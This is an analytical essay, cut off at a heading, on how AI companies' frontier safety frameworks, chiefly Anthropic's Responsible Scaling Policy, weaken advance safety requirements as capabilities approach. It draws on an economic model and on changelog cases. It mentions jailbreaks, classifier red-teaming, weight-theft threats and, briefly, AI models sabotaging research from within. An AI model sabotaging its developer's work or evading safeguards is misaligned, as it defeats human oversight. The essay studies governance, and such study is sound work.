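# Why safety requirements written years before the capability arrives drift toward the achievable

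## What it means to set a safety requirement in advance

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will manage the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two main parts of these policies. The company names the conditions under which it could be too dangerous to continue developing or deploying a model without more protection. It then commits to adding that protection once those conditions arrive, and to holding back development or deployment if the protection looks insufficient.

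Most of those conditions lay in the future when the companies wrote them down. Anthropic (2026) recalls that in September 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own. An *advance requirement* is a safeguard specified before the capability it addresses exists. Its author has to choose a level of protection before seeing the danger, and often has to pay for that protection later. Over the years, such requirements tend to move from the level that would make the risk low toward the level the company can manage. Weapons buyers and air pollution regulators, who have been writing requirements ahead of the technology for decades, met this problem before AI companies did.

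METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve AI companies with a safety framework in December 2025, out of twenty that had promised one at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped devise the idea of these frameworks.) Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, and its reviewers told four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full framework. Some companies must now publish one by law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that deal with safety frameworks, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Under California's law, though, each company still defines its own thresholds.

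### How an if-then commitment works

The basic unit of a framework is the *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model reaches a described level of ability, the *capability threshold*, then named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. A model that supplied the expertise to anyone who asked would remove that protection.

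Karnofsky's threshold is fairly specific. Picture someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep knowledge of the field. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Two obligations then follow:

- The developer may offer the model only in ways that make a determined user reliably fail to get the advice.
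- The developer may store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever steals them run it.

A developer that cannot yet do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Developers therefore need further defences, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. However, someone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without filters.

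The "if" condition is also hard to check. Nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those can hardly give good advice on a real weapon, but developers learn much less when a model does well. Some policies therefore include a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone is sure the model has it.

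The companies' own thresholds have the same form but looser wording. In the passages that METR collected, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's test is "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools they had in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". None of these terms has a number attached. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do and Google DeepMind at how much harm would result.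 Loose wording also lets a company relax a requirement without editing it, by deciding that a model must give more help before the help counts as "significant".

### Why companies wrote the requirements early

A company that waits until a model is plainly dangerous to decide what to do may not have time to respond, because dangerous abilities may appear quickly, while good security for model weights takes a long time to build. This is a reason to plan ahead, but the plan could be internal. The people who promoted published commitments in 2023 wanted more from them, and had three aims.

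One purpose of setting a requirement in advance was to force work on safeguards. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that a developer with such a policy has to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep building more capable models. Inside a growing company, this gives the people responsible for security a deadline and a claim on resources. There is some evidence that it worked. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter protection. Before it reached ASL-3, the company said that several teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it credits the policy with driving it to develop filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's account of its own policy, but the filters exist, and some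 other developers have built similar ones.

Another aim, which METR called "practice", was to try out methods for later law. Companies would run the tests and find out what went wrong, outsiders would compare and criticise the results, and regulators would inherit working methods and people who knew how to use them. METR did not expect the law simply to copy what companies had written, and thought outsiders would likely want higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, METR reworked the paragraph on this point because readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

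The remaining aim was to get people who disagree about whether a danger is close to agree on what should happen if it comes. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can accept the promise because the safeguards should come soon too, and someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept it because they expect it to require little more than testing. Anthropic also hoped to take its evidence to other companies and to governments when a threshold was crossed, so that they would act as well.

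These aims call for different levels of requirement. Legislators who want to know what safety would take, and people trying to build agreement about how serious the risk is, need an honest account of the requirements even if no company can currently meet them. A security team working to a deadline is better served by a target it has some chance of hitting. In 2023 a single list of safeguards had to serve both purposes.

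### The sufficient standard and the achievable standard

A *sufficient standard* is a requirement set by asking what would make the risk acceptably low. An *achievable standard* is one set by asking what the party bound by it can do within the time and cost it accepts. The two differ in the question their author started from, so they can still require the same level of protection.

The companies framed their safety requirements in terms of what would be sufficient. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, described the safeguards for each threshold as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI committed not to deploy models above its "High" threshold until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Neither phrase refers to the cost of the safeguards.

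For a time, a requirement based on the danger may also be one that a developer can meet. Anthropic's original ASL-3 security standard required enough protection that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal model weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic had based the ASL-3 safeguards on its view of the danger, and it later found that it could put them in place alone and at reasonable cost.

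Now suppose that a later model would be so destructive in the hands of a hostile government that the risk is acceptable only if no government can steal it. RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale of protection for model weights that runs from SL1, which holds off amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. This model would need SL5. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The company can achieve only a lower level of protection by itself, however much it wants to comply.

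A company can always satisfy the sufficient standard by not building the model, so "not possible" here means that it cannot meet SL5 now and carry on as before. METR wrote at the outset that some imaginable capabilities would need protections very far from anything achievable at the time, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. What is achievable therefore always depends partly on how much delay and expense a company decides to accept. A company willing to lose two years could achieve more than one willing to lose two months. When a company reports that it cannot meet a requirement, it is usually describing both a technical limit and its own choice about delay and expense, and an outsider may find it hard to tell how much of each there is.

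Anthropic has since separated the two standards in writing. One is a set of measures it plans to pursue whatever others do, and the other is a more ambitious set it thinks the whole industry would need.

### Drift and justified revision

*Drift* is movement of a requirement, or of the test that triggers it, toward the achievable without new evidence that the lower level suffices.

The definition covers the trigger as well as the requirement because a company can ease its obligation by loosening either. A company might promise strong security for any model that gives real help with biological weapons, then fall behind schedule on the security. It can rewrite the promise to require less security, or keep the wording and decide that only more substantial help counts. Either way, it goes ahead with the same model under the same protection, but someone comparing two versions of the policy would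 see only the first change.

Revision alone is not a sign of drift. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own updating, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone. The companies were guessing about models that nobody had built, so they probably got some requirements wrong, and some of their errors must have been on the side of too much caution. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), described how new evidence about the danger could justify relaxing a requirement. It allowed that by the time models had capabilities that might call for stricter safeguards, there might be evidence that the stricter standard "is not necessary", for example because defenders could use similar capabilities too.

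Learning that a requirement is hard to meet is different from learning that the risk is smaller than expected. Suppose two companies each promise to protect a model against theft by states, then reduce the promise to protection against criminals. The first does so because a careful trial showed that people with the model get no further toward a weapon than people without it. The second does so because its head of security reported that the work would take three more years. Only the second company has drifted, even if the new wording is identical in both policies.

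A requirement can drift without anyone acting in bad faith or even making a mistake. The second company may have decent reasons for going ahead, perhaps because it believes that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. These are reasons to accept more risk, but they don't show that the lower level of protection is enough.

Three questions help in judging any particular change:

1. Did new evidence show that the old level was unnecessary?
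2. Did the change come when compliance was about to bind?
3. Did it lower costs for the party that made it?

A change to a safety requirement can come at the last moment, save its author a great deal of money, and still be justified. The best evidence about a dangerous capability tends to arrive when models are close to having it, which is also when the requirement is about to take effect, so well-founded corrections will come at the same time as convenient ones. Savings are even weaker evidence that a change is unjustified, since dropping a safeguard that was never needed also saves money. Suspicious timing and a large saving are reasons to examine the evidence more closely, but the answer to the first question has to decide whether the change was justified.

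The question about the danger is the hardest of the three to answer from outside the company. Anyone can compare the date of a revision with the date of a model release and roughly estimate what the old requirement would have cost. But the evidence about the danger is mostly inside the company, and Anterola and colleagues note that developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Sometimes the company does not know either. By the definition used here, a company that relaxes a requirement because it can no longer tell whether the danger is real has drifted, even if the danger later turns out to have been slight.

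## How an author who must later comply chooses the requirement

A company that writes a frontier safety framework is setting a requirement for itself. It benefits from publishing a strict one because employees, customers and legislators like strict promises, but it may suffer later if it cannot keep them. A small model can illustrate this trade-off, but its numbers are arbitrary, so it is not evidence about how any company behaves.

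### A model of the choice

Suppose the strength of a safeguard is measured from 0 to 100, and a strength of 90 would make the risk acceptably low. The company writes its requirement years before the capability arrives, promising a safeguard of strength R. It does not yet know A, the strength of the strongest safeguard it will be able to build in time. Suppose A is equally likely to be any value from 20 to 80.

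Each point promised brings the company a gain of v, whether or not it later delivers. Each point by which the promise turns out to exceed A costs it c. That loss could be a fine, public embarrassment, or the delay while the company catches up. The author picks the R that makes this expression as large as possible:

vR − c · E[max(0, R − A)]

The term max(0, R − A) is the shortfall, which is zero if the company can do at least what it promised, and E is the average over the values A might take.

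To find the best promise, consider raising R by one point. The author gains v for certain. The extra point costs c only if A comes out below R, since otherwise the company can deliver that point too. Write F(R) for the chance that A comes out below R, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of A. The author should keep raising the promise as long as v is larger than c · F(R), and stop at the promise R∗ where the two are equal:

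F(R∗) = v/c

When A is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80, F(R) = (R − 20)/60, and so

R∗ = 20 + 60v/c

This holds as long as c is larger than v. If c is smaller, the author gains more from each extra point promised than they could lose by it, so they promise 100. The table sets v at 1 and shows the promise for three values of c. It also shows the promise when A is harder to predict and could lie anywhere from 0 to 100.

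| Loss per point of shortfall (c) | Chance of falling short | Promise if A is 20 to 80 | Promise if A is 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 68 | 80 |
| 4 | 25% | 35 | 25 |
| 10 | 10% | 26 | 10 |

The formula does not include the sufficient level, 90. Even an author who knows exactly what would make the risk low would promise the same level if new research moved the sufficient level to 85 or 95. An author who promised 90 anyway would certainly fall short, by 40 points on average. With c at 4, that author can expect 90 − 160 = −70, compared with 27.5 for an author who promises 35.

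The formula is an old solution to the newsvendor problem from operations research, in which a newspaper seller must order copies before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses a sale for each copy too few and wastes each copy too many. The chance of having enough copies should therefore equal the cost of ordering one too few, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many. In the model, promising one point too few forgoes v, while promising one too many loses a net c − v, so the ratio is again v/c.

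*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) derives a version for factory managers. Under the old Soviet system, managers benefited from understating what their factories could produce, because they would then get a lower quota. A reform introduced in 1971 let them choose their own target, with a bonus that grew with the target and a deduction for every unit of shortfall. If the manager earns nothing for beating the target, Weitzman's formula reduces to v/c. Weitzman thought the scheme was clever. Planners needed to know roughly what each factory would produce, and a manager who is certain of the factory's output does best by reporting it truthfully. But the same incentive leads a company to write a safety requirement that forecasts what it can build, while someone reading the requirement wants to know what would make the risk low.

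### Writing low, and writing high then cutting

An author can arrive at an achievable requirement by two routes, and they leave very different traces.

Suppose the penalty seems remote at first, because the capability is years away and the people who would have to comply may have left by then. The author treats c as 1.25 and promises 68. As the capability approaches, staff and journalists start asking whether the company will be ready, and c rises to 4. If the author can rewrite the policy freely, the best promise is now 35, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger or about what the company can build. In practice, the company also learns A as the date approaches, and its best promise is then exactly A for any c above v, so a company that promised 68 and finds it can reach 50 will want to promise 50.

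An author who takes the penalty seriously from the start, with c at 10, sets the requirement at 26. The author's company then has a 90% chance of keeping its promise. It will probably never need to weaken its policy, and it will have an excellent record of compliance.

Anyone can detect a weakened requirement by comparing two versions of a policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes it traced had weakened or removed a commitment, though new evidence may have justified some of these. A requirement that was low from the beginning is much harder to spot, because the drift toward the achievable happened before publication, when the author wrote down less than they thought would be sufficient. An outsider would have to work out independently what would be sufficient to see the difference.

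A good compliance record can therefore be misleading. In political science, several scholars had noticed by the 1990s that states mostly keep their international agreements even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little they would not have done anyway. They imagine a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and switches to easier music. It still makes few mistakes, so a school board member wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless.

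### Heavier penalties and longer waits

People who distrust companies' promises often ask for heavier penalties. In the model, a heavier penalty makes the company more likely to keep its promise, but only because the company promises less. Raising the penalty c from 4 to 10 lowers the chance of a shortfall from 25% to 10%, but it also lowers the promise from 35 to 26.

Some experimental evidence on this comes from games about climate agreements. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) put participants in groups of three. Each could earn money by producing units, but the more the group produced, the more likely each member was to suffer a disaster and earn nothing that round. Members could pledge to stay below a limit they chose themselves. In some groups, those who broke a pledge paid a fine for every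 unit above the limit.

The fines raised compliance from 90% to 98%. With fines, 19% of pledges were ambitious, meaning below what the participant had been producing beforehand, compared with 33% without fines. Production did not fall. However, the average pledge was about the same with and without fines, so I consider this weak support for the model at best. Participants could also avoid fines by staying out of the agreement, just as a company can avoid a penalty for breaking its framework by not publishing one.

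*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) examines pledges that cost nothing to break. Groups of five students set a joint target, made individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute. On average, the target was higher than the pledges, and the pledges were higher than the contributions. In some versions, the players also graded each other. Higher pledges earned better grades when the grading came right after the pledges, but worse grades when it came after the contributions, because many players had promised a lot and then given little. Players pledged somewhat more in both versions than in games without grading, so the prospect of a bad grade, which cost no money, evidently did not make them more careful about what they promised.

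The length of the wait also matters, because a company finds it harder to predict what it will be able to do in five years than in one. In the last column of the table, this extra uncertainty lowers the promise from 35 to 25 when c is 4, but raises it from 68 to 80 when c is 1.25. The author with c at 4 wants to be 75% sure of keeping the promise, and so must promise less when A could be very low. The author with c at 1.25 accepts an 80% chance of falling short, and has more reason to aim high when A could be very high. The effect changes direction at c = 2, where the author promises 50 at both levels of uncertainty.

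Treaties seem to resemble the cautious case. According to *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), states are often unsure what a commitment will cost to implement, so they often negotiate agreements that essentially preserve the status quo.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

The author who writes 68 and later cuts it may have been sincere. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one when somebody makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's goals have not changed.

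Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it could discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for flood protection. But once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them. People can see this in advance, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers get into this position by choosing the best action at each moment, rather than by being "stupid or evil". The announcement could discourage building only if people expected the government to stick to it.

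A company also gets much of the benefit of a published safety requirement early. The requirement may help it hire people who care about safety, or persuade legislators that it is serious. By the time the capability arrives, the company already has those benefits, and its remaining decision is mostly about the cost of complying. Suppose it promised 68 and can reach only 50. With c at 4, leaving the promise in place costs it 18 × 4 = 72, so it will want to revise the policy unless revising would cost more than 72.

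Everyone in the flood plain example sees the reversal coming, but not all readers of safety frameworks did. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up what many people had understood as a promise to pause on its own if necessary. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, had expected the company to weaken its commitments, while another wrote that people had relied on them when making career decisions. A further objection in the comments was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

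Karnofsky (2026), who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and led the revision at Anthropic, disputes that the company could change its policy at any time. He says he began pushing for the new version a year earlier and that getting there took a great deal of work. That work is a real deterrent, but a company will still do it if keeping the old promise would be more burdensome. Readers who expect this will trust the company's promise less from the start, which hurts even a company that would have kept its word.

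Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow to change, for example by having a legislature set economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A company could likewise commit to waiting two years after announcing any weakening of its framework before putting it into effect. The delay would stop the company from cutting a requirement just before it applied. But it would also hold up corrections that new evidence justified, and an author who knew that a mistake would last two years would probably promise less.

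Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. He has a reason to say this, since he is defending a revision he led, but it is what the model predicts for an author who discovers that c is higher than he thought.

### What would change the result

The sufficient level does not affect the promise because the author's payoff does not depend on it. Suppose the author also loses 1 for every point by which the promise falls short of the sufficient level of 90, perhaps because an independent expert publishes the gap. Raising the promise by a point now brings the author 2 instead of 1, so the author stops where F(R∗) = 2/c. With c at 4, the promise rises from 35 to 50. This is a large improvement, but the author would still choose 50 if the sufficient level were 85. With c at 4, a promise of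 90 would require a loss of more than 3 per point, and the company would then be certain to miss its target.

When the payoff comes only at the sufficient level, the company promises either that level or just what it is sure to reach, because nothing in between is worth promising. Suppose a government will buy only from companies that promise 90, and its business is worth 100 to the company. A promise of 90 has an average shortfall of 40 points. If the penalty per point, c, is 1.25, the expected penalty is 50 and the company promises 90. If c is 4, the expected penalty is 160 and the company promises only the 20 it is sure to reach. If the penalty seems remote when the company writes its policy but becomes real later, the requirement can drop from 90 to 20.

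The model also treats A as a matter of luck, although a company can often do more by trying harder. Weitzman considers this for his factory managers. If the company can close any shortfall at a cost of 2 per point, it will do that rather than pay a penalty of 4. It then chooses its promise as if c were 2, which gives 50, and always delivers. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 no longer lowers the promise. METR and others hoped published requirements would work this way, and a heavy penalty does help when extra effort can close the gap. It helps much less with something like SL5 security, which a company may be unable to reach without a long pause, however much it spends.

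Giving the company credit for beating its promise leads it to promise less, because it can still earn part of the credit later. If it earns half a point for every point by which it beats its promise, and c is still 4, Weitzman's formula puts the promise at about 29 instead of 35.

Finally, a heavier penalty might make each promised point worth more, because readers have more reason to believe it. Only the ratio of v to c matters, so if both double, the promise stays the same, and if c doubles while v more than doubles, the promise rises. Downs and colleagues show how stronger enforcement can support more ambitious commitments. In their trade treaty example, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, while a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of about 37%. Each state accepts the threat because it benefits when the other complies. A company that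 publishes a framework by itself gets no such benefit unless its rivals respond.

### Whether authors calculate at all

One objection is that nobody writes a safety policy this way. Karnofsky writes that the goals in the early policies came from "abstract views" of what would make the risk low, and that nobody had set them by weighing ambition against achievability. Even people who try to solve this kind of problem tend to get it wrong. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, they order too close to the average demand, which in the model would mean promises closer to 50 than the formula gives.

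But a requirement can also end up close to what is achievable without anyone planning it, for example through bargaining inside the company. A draft goes to the people who would have to do the work, and they object to whatever they think they can't deliver. The head of security strikes out one item and the product team softens another, and neither has to think about the policy as a whole. Karnofsky was counting on this. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and "would push back on what wasn't". They evidently didn't push back on everything, since he now describes the goals for the higher capability levels as "not close to achievable". Perhaps people object less to work that is years away.

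Selection among companies can also favor achievable requirements. Suppose several companies write requirements without considering what they can achieve, and some prove impossible to meet. A company that keeps an impossible requirement has to stop building more capable models and loses its lead, while one that revises the requirement continues. Some years later, the companies at the frontier will mostly have requirements they can meet, even if none of them set out to write achievable ones.

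A more serious weakness of the model is that it can fit almost any promise. A penalty that seemed remote would explain an ambitious promise, and a penalty that seemed heavy would explain a modest one. Because outsiders cannot observe c, they can learn almost nothing from a single version of a policy about whether the model is right. They can learn more from how the policy changes. If the model is roughly right, companies should weaken demanding requirements as the compliance date approaches, even when the evidence about the danger has stayed the same.

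## How requirements are rewritten as the capability approaches

Anthropic keeps a public changelog for its policy and explains most of its revisions, which makes its changes easier to follow and to criticise than those of most AI companies. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers September 2023 to July 2026. Some revisions changed the tests for dangerous capabilities. Others changed the safeguards, where the security of model weights has caused most of the trouble.

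### What it takes to protect model weights

RAND published its scale of security levels in 2024. It defined each level by the strongest attack a developer at that level could probably withstand, and sketched the people, time and money such an attack might involve.

| Level | Strongest attack the developer can probably withstand | Attacker's resources, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
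| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At SL5, the attacker is a well-funded intelligence agency that has made stealing the weights a top priority. It can recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre, or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. To keep the agency out, a developer would have to hold the weights on an isolated network with very few outside links, guard the buildings to the same standard, and limit how far it trusts its own staff and suppliers.

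AI companies work in nearly the opposite way. Their researchers experiment on new models every day, and their customers reach the finished ones over the internet. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The obstacle was partly technical, but Karnofsky stresses his doubt that a company could adopt such extreme measures any time soon and still develop AI at high speed.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, meant mainly to stop criminals, was well below this, and the company left the next standard, ASL-4, mostly blank. *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay about what succeeding at AI safety would involve, predicted that ASL-4 would require defence against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter took this to mean roughly SL4, and thought it too weak for model weights that governments would badly want.

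### From a list of controls to an outcome

The original policy listed specific technical and operational safeguards for ASL-3. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with an overall standard, requirements for meeting it, and a clearer statement of which attackers the security had to stop. The company wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks and what worked.

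On the same day, Anthropic published the detail separately, in what it called "non-binding descriptions" of its plans for ASL-3, which included seventeen kinds of security measure. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights. The company would plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Several measures addressed its own staff, including a structured programme against insider threats and tests in which hired attackers would simulate theft by employees.

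This change from a list of controls to a required outcome does not look like drift. A required outcome can be stricter, because a company can install every control on a list and still have its model weights stolen, but if it has promised to stop criminals, it has to find controls that work. The revision also came seven months before ASL-3 took effect, and it did not obviously lower the level of protection.

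Basing the standard on a description of the attacker changed where drift could happen later, because the company could ease the standard by editing that description. Compliance also became harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can go through a list of controls item by item, but to find out whether a company would withstand a criminal syndicate, the auditor has to mount a convincing attack or rely on the company's own analysis.

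Version 2.0 also contains a reduction that was justified, even though it saved the company some effort. Anthropic had promised to protect its ASL-2 models, the less dangerous tier, against distillation, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on its outputs. It dropped the promise because models at that tier had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. A copy of a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon would not help either, so the lower requirement was enough for that danger.

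### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise was useful mainly because it committed the company to writing the next set of requirements some time before they applied, when it did not yet have a finished model waiting for release.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, two months before it released its first model under ASL-3. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fit into uniform levels. A model might be far ahead in biology and behind in AI research, so preparing a whole new level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity". Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

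This explanation has some merit, since in the same version Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two and added detail about the safeguards for each half, which was part of the work it had promised. The explanation supports organising the requirements by capability instead of by level, but it does not explain why the company could not finish them by the same deadline. A duty to reconsider a list of thresholds is also much weaker than a duty to define the next safeguards, because a company can reconsider the list and leave it unchanged.

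The answers to the three questions from the opening section reflect poorly on Anthropic here. The company offered no new evidence about the danger, the deadline was close, and it avoided committing in writing to standards it might not be able to meet. Karnofsky had begun pushing for a different kind of policy in February 2025, the month before, so at least one senior person was already unhappy with where the higher levels were leading. *Obsolete*, a newsletter about AI, criticised the company that May for releasing an ASL-3 model without first doing what it had once promised.

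Anthropic later wrote that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That was a fair reason in 2023, but by the spring of 2025 ASL-4 was the next level up.

### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 security would stop theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. On May 14, 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it widened this exclusion to cover any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model had not needed these protections but that upcoming ones were increasingly likely to.

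On its website, Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote. The change is more significant on RAND's scale, which groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3. A developer that leaves its most capable insiders out of its security requirement therefore falls short of that level in one important respect.

In the changelog, Anthropic defended the exclusion by going through the threats that ASL-3 was supposed to address:

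- With biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get this from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than from stolen weights. Few employees could steal a model anyway, so they added little to the risk.
- With AI research, the company worried about models sabotaging its work from the inside, and a model can do that without anyone stealing it.

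These claims concern the danger itself, which is the right kind of reason for lowering a requirement, but the reasoning about biological weapons has gaps. One employee who stole the weights and published them would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards, while a company that discovers a jailbreak can usually respond to it. Jailbreaks may well be the more likely route, but theft could still be likely enough to matter. If theft contributes so little to these threats, it is hard to see why the company should work so hard to stop criminals from stealing the weights.

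Anthropic also cited nothing it had learned that spring. It mentioned no trial, incident or test, and could have made the same argument in 2023.

Karnofsky supplies a reason that does not appear in the changelog. People inside the company, he writes, understood "ASL-3 security" in two different ways. Some thought that even skilled technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought that sophisticated insiders had never been part of the goal. He believes the company probably met this easier version even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. (Weights are enormous files, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is more likely to get caught.)

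Anthropic therefore had a choice between an ambitious standard it could not meet in time and a modest one it perhaps already met. It chose the modest one eight days before the standard applied. Unless it had unpublished evidence, this is drift as defined here. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk. The amendment did not require it to remove any protection against its own staff, and several of the measures it had planned in 2024 would hinder a dishonest employee as well as an outsider. But it could have made its case a year earlier, when nobody would have had reason to connect the case with a product launch.

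### Where the ASL-3 deadline worked

The other half of ASL-3 was about jailbreaks, and here Anthropic did roughly what it had set out to do. Its filters for chemical and biological weapons are classifiers, separate models that check what users send and what the main model writes back.

Karnofsky's description of the work shows why a company might never do it without a deadline. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and keep those systems fast and cheap. Others had to deal with customers whose innocent questions the classifiers had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. The companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to follow the same rules. Most of the people involved had other priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance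 to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth everything that went into it, which makes his account more believable.

The company has since become much better at testing these defences. Between April and September 2026 it paid outsiders to find jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers, then compared their work with that of an automated system on eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to reach this point and had only "moderate confidence" that it would. The results show how well the company can find jailbreaks, but they don't show how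 many remain.

Karnofsky concludes that a published goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal record will run faster than one trying to beat the world record. The jailbreak work is a good example, because nobody at the company knew at the start that it would succeed, but every team could see what it had to do next.

### Why ASL-4 gave people so little to do

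Preparation for ASL-4 went differently. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach capabilities requiring ASL-4 or higher within two years. People generally understood the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps resist their jailbreaks as well. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time other than pausing AI development, possibly for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same.

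He thought both were bad ideas for a company acting alone. That left the people working on ASL-4 without the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3, and with two poor options. They could try long shots, which might produce very strong protection but would more likely waste a lot of effort. Or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon, because AI progress slowed or governments imposed a pause on everyone.

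That depended partly on how much delay the company would accept. If Anthropic had been willing to stop for two years, ASL-4 would have been a demanding project with a clear next step.

Karnofsky's account also helps to date the drift, because he doubted some of the early goals from the beginning. In 2023 he already thought that a company could not protect its weights from states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway because he wanted people to agree that it was desirable and start working toward it. If time ran out, he thought, they would "figure something out". He also assumed that companies would find such policies easier to revise than Anthropic found them to be.

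Anthropic set its requirements high at first and lowered them mostly through later revisions. The early policy does not appear to have been limited to what the company was sure it could achieve. ASL-4 is an intermediate case because Anthropic never finished writing it. People inside the company treated it as a requirement to stop state actors, but the published text was vague enough that Anthropic could have interpreted it more leniently when the time came.

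Karnofsky stands to benefit from portraying the old goals as naive, but he would have benefited more from claiming that they had always been flexible targets. His admission that he promoted a goal he thought might be impossible doesn't make him look especially good, and it matches the changelog.

### Version 3.0 and the two columns

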